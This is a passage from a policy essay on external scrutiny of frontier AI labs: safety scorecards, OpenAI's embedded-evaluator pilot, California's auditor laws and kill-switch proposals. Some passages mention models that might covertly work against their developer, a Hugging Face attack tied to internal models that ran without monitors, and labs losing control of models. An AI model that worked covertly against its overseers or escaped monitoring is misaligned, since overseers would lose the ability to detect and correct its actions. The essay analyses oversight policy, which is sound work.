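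Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for filters and monitoring, which a developer can't enforce on a model running on someone else's computers. But it doesn't explain why a developer would not test for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results, which matter even more when nobody can recall the model.

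Two other studies are narrower. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* examined whether 13 organisations publish what happens after people start using their models. Of the four studies, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the widest range of company disclosures.

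| Scorecard | Companies | Evidence | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 | Public documents and a company survey | Best grade C+; three companies failed |
| White House commitments, 2025 | 16 | Public disclosures | Average 52%; OpenAI highest at 83%; average for securing model weights 17% |
| Partnership on AI, 2026 | 13 | More than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports | Moderate progress on incident reporting among the leaders, limited progress elsewhere |
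| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 13 | What companies disclose about their models | Average 40 out of 100 |

Partnership on AI found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. It also warned that under new laws and voluntary schemes, information increasingly goes privately to officials or other companies. The recipients may benefit, but a scorecard based on public documents won't include this information.

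### When a high score means good writing

Eleven of the 16 companies in the White House study scored zero for securing their model weights. The average across all 16 was 17 percent, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. A company that scored zero disclosed nothing the researchers could credit, but it may still protect its weights.

Researchers who can see only public documents can score a lab that has drifted above one that hasn't. They would give a lower score to a lab that keeps its weights behind excellent security but publishes nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves, than to a lab that publishes a detailed security policy its engineers ignore whenever it slows them down.

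The safety index has a similar weakness because its reviewers had to rely largely on company documents, even in the five categories other than information sharing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received their best grades for information sharing, which accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, compared with four for safety frameworks. Their lead doesn't depend on those grades, since leaving them out would lower each lab's simple average by only about 0.1 to 0.15 of a grade point.

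A lab can also lose points for disclosing a failure that a more secretive lab would have hidden. Scorers could reduce this problem by separating promises a lab broke from promises it hasn't shown it kept, and by giving labs credit for reporting their own failures.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends treating the grades as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves, not as certificates that their products are safe. A customer could use a low grade to decide which questions to ask before signing a contract. A fall in a lab's grade is a reason to look for drift, but the change may come from new questions, new reviewers or an unanswered survey. xAI, for instance, dropped from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it did not answer.

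### Assessors inside the lab

An outside evaluator has to work inside a lab to find out whether its engineers ignore a security policy. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, because those events happened much earlier in development. The danger also depended on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors covered every use of the models and how staff responded to an alarm. An outsider can't discover either by questioning a model through its public interface.

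On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By then the details of the attack were public and Anthropic had made the same promise. Two months after Altman's pledge, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice | Six people inside for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
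| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools to analyse models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a few models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many old transcripts |

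OpenAI also made a preliminary agreement with METR for a second project, on its monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four groups credible and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

He is right so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. If OpenAI widens access in the next phase, it will have kept its September pledge late, but if it says the current terms fulfilled the pledge, it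 will be interpreting the pledge more narrowly.

#### Who may talk, and what they may publish

Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The rule may protect trade secrets, but it also means an engineer who wants to report a broken promise can't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

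Apollo also needs confirmation before it can publish what employees tell it. Suppose an approved engineer says that monitors were off during a training run. Apollo may report this if OpenAI formally attests to it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from a log. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers still wouldn't know whether the engineer was mistaken or OpenAI declined to avoid embarrassment, so access to the logs matters more than the right to mention a refusal.

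OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. If Apollo could not explain those limits, readers could think it had answered a question that it was not allowed to investigate.

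Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but the public would have to infer the findings from the committee's actions.

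OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for an unfixed security flaw, but not for a promise the company has already broken.

#### Independence and coverage

OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which in other fields limit how soon people can move between an auditor and its client. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the people it sends. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an outsider shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI's promises. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered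 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Even a fully independent assessor can miss a breach if it sees too little. Suppose a lab promises to monitor all its training runs but leaves 10 of 500 unmonitored. An assessor who examines one run at random has a 2 percent chance of picking an unmonitored one. With 50 random runs, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 65 percent. METR's first assessment covers a single run. That choice makes sense because the run is OpenAI's largest and perhaps its most dangerous, but a clean result would be weak evidence about the others.

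The four projects mostly study how models behave and whether safeguards detect that behavior. They were not set up to go through OpenAI's framework line by line, but Apollo's approach could be adapted to do that. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A good claim to start with would be "Our monitors ran on every internal test in October."

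Other labs have made similar arrangements. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and wants the law to require them at all frontier labs. A White House accord on superintelligence also advocates such steps. The pilot that METR ran at four labs in early 2026 is still the closest thing to a comparison between companies. METR wrote a private report for each lab as well as the public one, and it could disclose only the non-public information that the labs approved.

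### California's auditor laws

A lab can end a voluntary assessment whenever it likes. In September 2026 California passed two laws about outside auditors, but neither requires a lab to hire one.

Senate Bill 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says they must have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. According to Moses, a lab that volunteers for an audit may benefit if someone later sues it over harm from its AI, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.

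From 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems to join a state registry and meet standards for independence and reporting. This should make it harder for a lab to rely on a narrowed reading of its commitments and present a friendly consultant as an outside assessor, but it won't help if the lab chooses not to be audited.

Governor Newsom tried to speed things up on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to do its preparatory work on the registry. It also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

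- making large labs host verification organisations on site for regular audits;
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that labs must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include a range of cases in which a lab loses control of a model.

The recommendations came out on 18 November and go further. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

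Verification during training would cover labs' internal use of their models, where system cards don't help and California's summaries are secret. For the public to detect drift too, lawmakers would have to require verifiers to publish which promises a lab had broken, even if they withheld the technical details. None of this is law yet. Moses notes that a California bill normally takes effect the January after it passes, unless two thirds of the legislature agree to treat it as urgent. California might therefore not require labs to accept audits until 2028, the year Illinois begins to require them.

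### Is it worth auditing a weak promise?

Gallagher doubts that audits alone would achieve much. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. A certificate could even do harm, because customers might read "independently verified" as "safe", and under SB 813 a lab might use the audit in its defence in court.

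She is right about what such a certificate would prove, but an auditor would not have needed a demanding standard to detect some of the worst failures of the past two years. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for its contractors for 11 months, and OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could have found both by asking for proof that each safeguard was on everywhere the lab used its models.

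The more serious worry is that audits would give labs another reason to promise little, since a perfect record on five vague commitments would look better than a mixed record on 50 precise ones. Auditors can counter this by giving separate verdicts on whether the lab kept its promises and whether those promises are adequate to the risk. The European Code already asks labs to assess themselves on both. Auditors should also list any promises the lab has dropped since the last audit.

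The question in Newsom's order was whether outsiders could verify labs' documents under standards that a verification organisation had judged adequate. Labs would then no longer decide what counts as adequate, but if they choose and pay their verifiers, a lenient verifier will attract more business. The November recommendations avoid this by having the state set the minimum standard.

Gallagher describes a compromise proposed by Gillian Hadfield, an academic who advised on those recommendations, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what results it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to work out the technical methods. This partly answers the objection that lawmakers can't keep up with the technology, because they wouldn't have to write the tests. It works only if the government is willing to take away the licence of a body that passes everyone.

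### Has outside scrutiny changed anything?

Labs often change something soon after criticism, and critics are quick to take credit. Their claim to have caused the change is strong if the lab had shown no earlier sign of making it, acted on the specific complaint, and had no other obvious reason to act, but few recent cases meet all three conditions.

| Change | What came before it | Did scrutiny cause it? |
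|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops exit terms that threatened departing staff's shares | Vox reveals the terms | Yes |
| Anthropic revises its February 2026 argument about automated research | METR finds that the argument doesn't support its conclusion | Yes |
| OpenAI admits embedded assessors | The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own pledge | Probably in part |
| Google publishes the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reporters ask where it is | Unclear; Google had already promised one |
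| Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card | The Midas Project asks about tests of Deep Think | Only the timing suggests it |
| OpenAI says it will clarify its rule on misalignment safeguards | OpenAI's own system card, before the watchdog's complaint | No |

The exit terms are the clearest case, because OpenAI withdrew them only after they became public. The story also reached OpenAI's staff, the people the company most needed not to upset, who could see that the terms might one day apply to them. For the risk report, METR had the unpublished material it needed to identify a specific weakness, and Anthropic had agreed to be reviewed.

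Deep Think is a weaker case than it first appears. Google released the new model and its card within days of the Midas Project's questions, but a major model takes longer than that to prepare, so Google must have already planned the launch. The questions may have affected what Google wrote in the card, but outsiders can't tell without an earlier draft.

There is even less evidence that scorecards influence companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies and that more than half of them now answer it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five took part again in July, when the index covered nine companies instead of eight. The answers help readers, but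 answering a survey takes little effort, and over the same period the reviewers found that the leading labs had weakened their promises to pause.

A table like this one can't show all the influence that outside readers have. A lab that knows METR or the Midas Project will read its next card may fix a problem before publication, much as American manufacturers promised to cut pollution before the first emissions figures came out. Scrutiny can also fail to change what a lab does. A month after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used the same reading of the same rule for its next model, even though the criticism was public and the attorney general's office knew about it.
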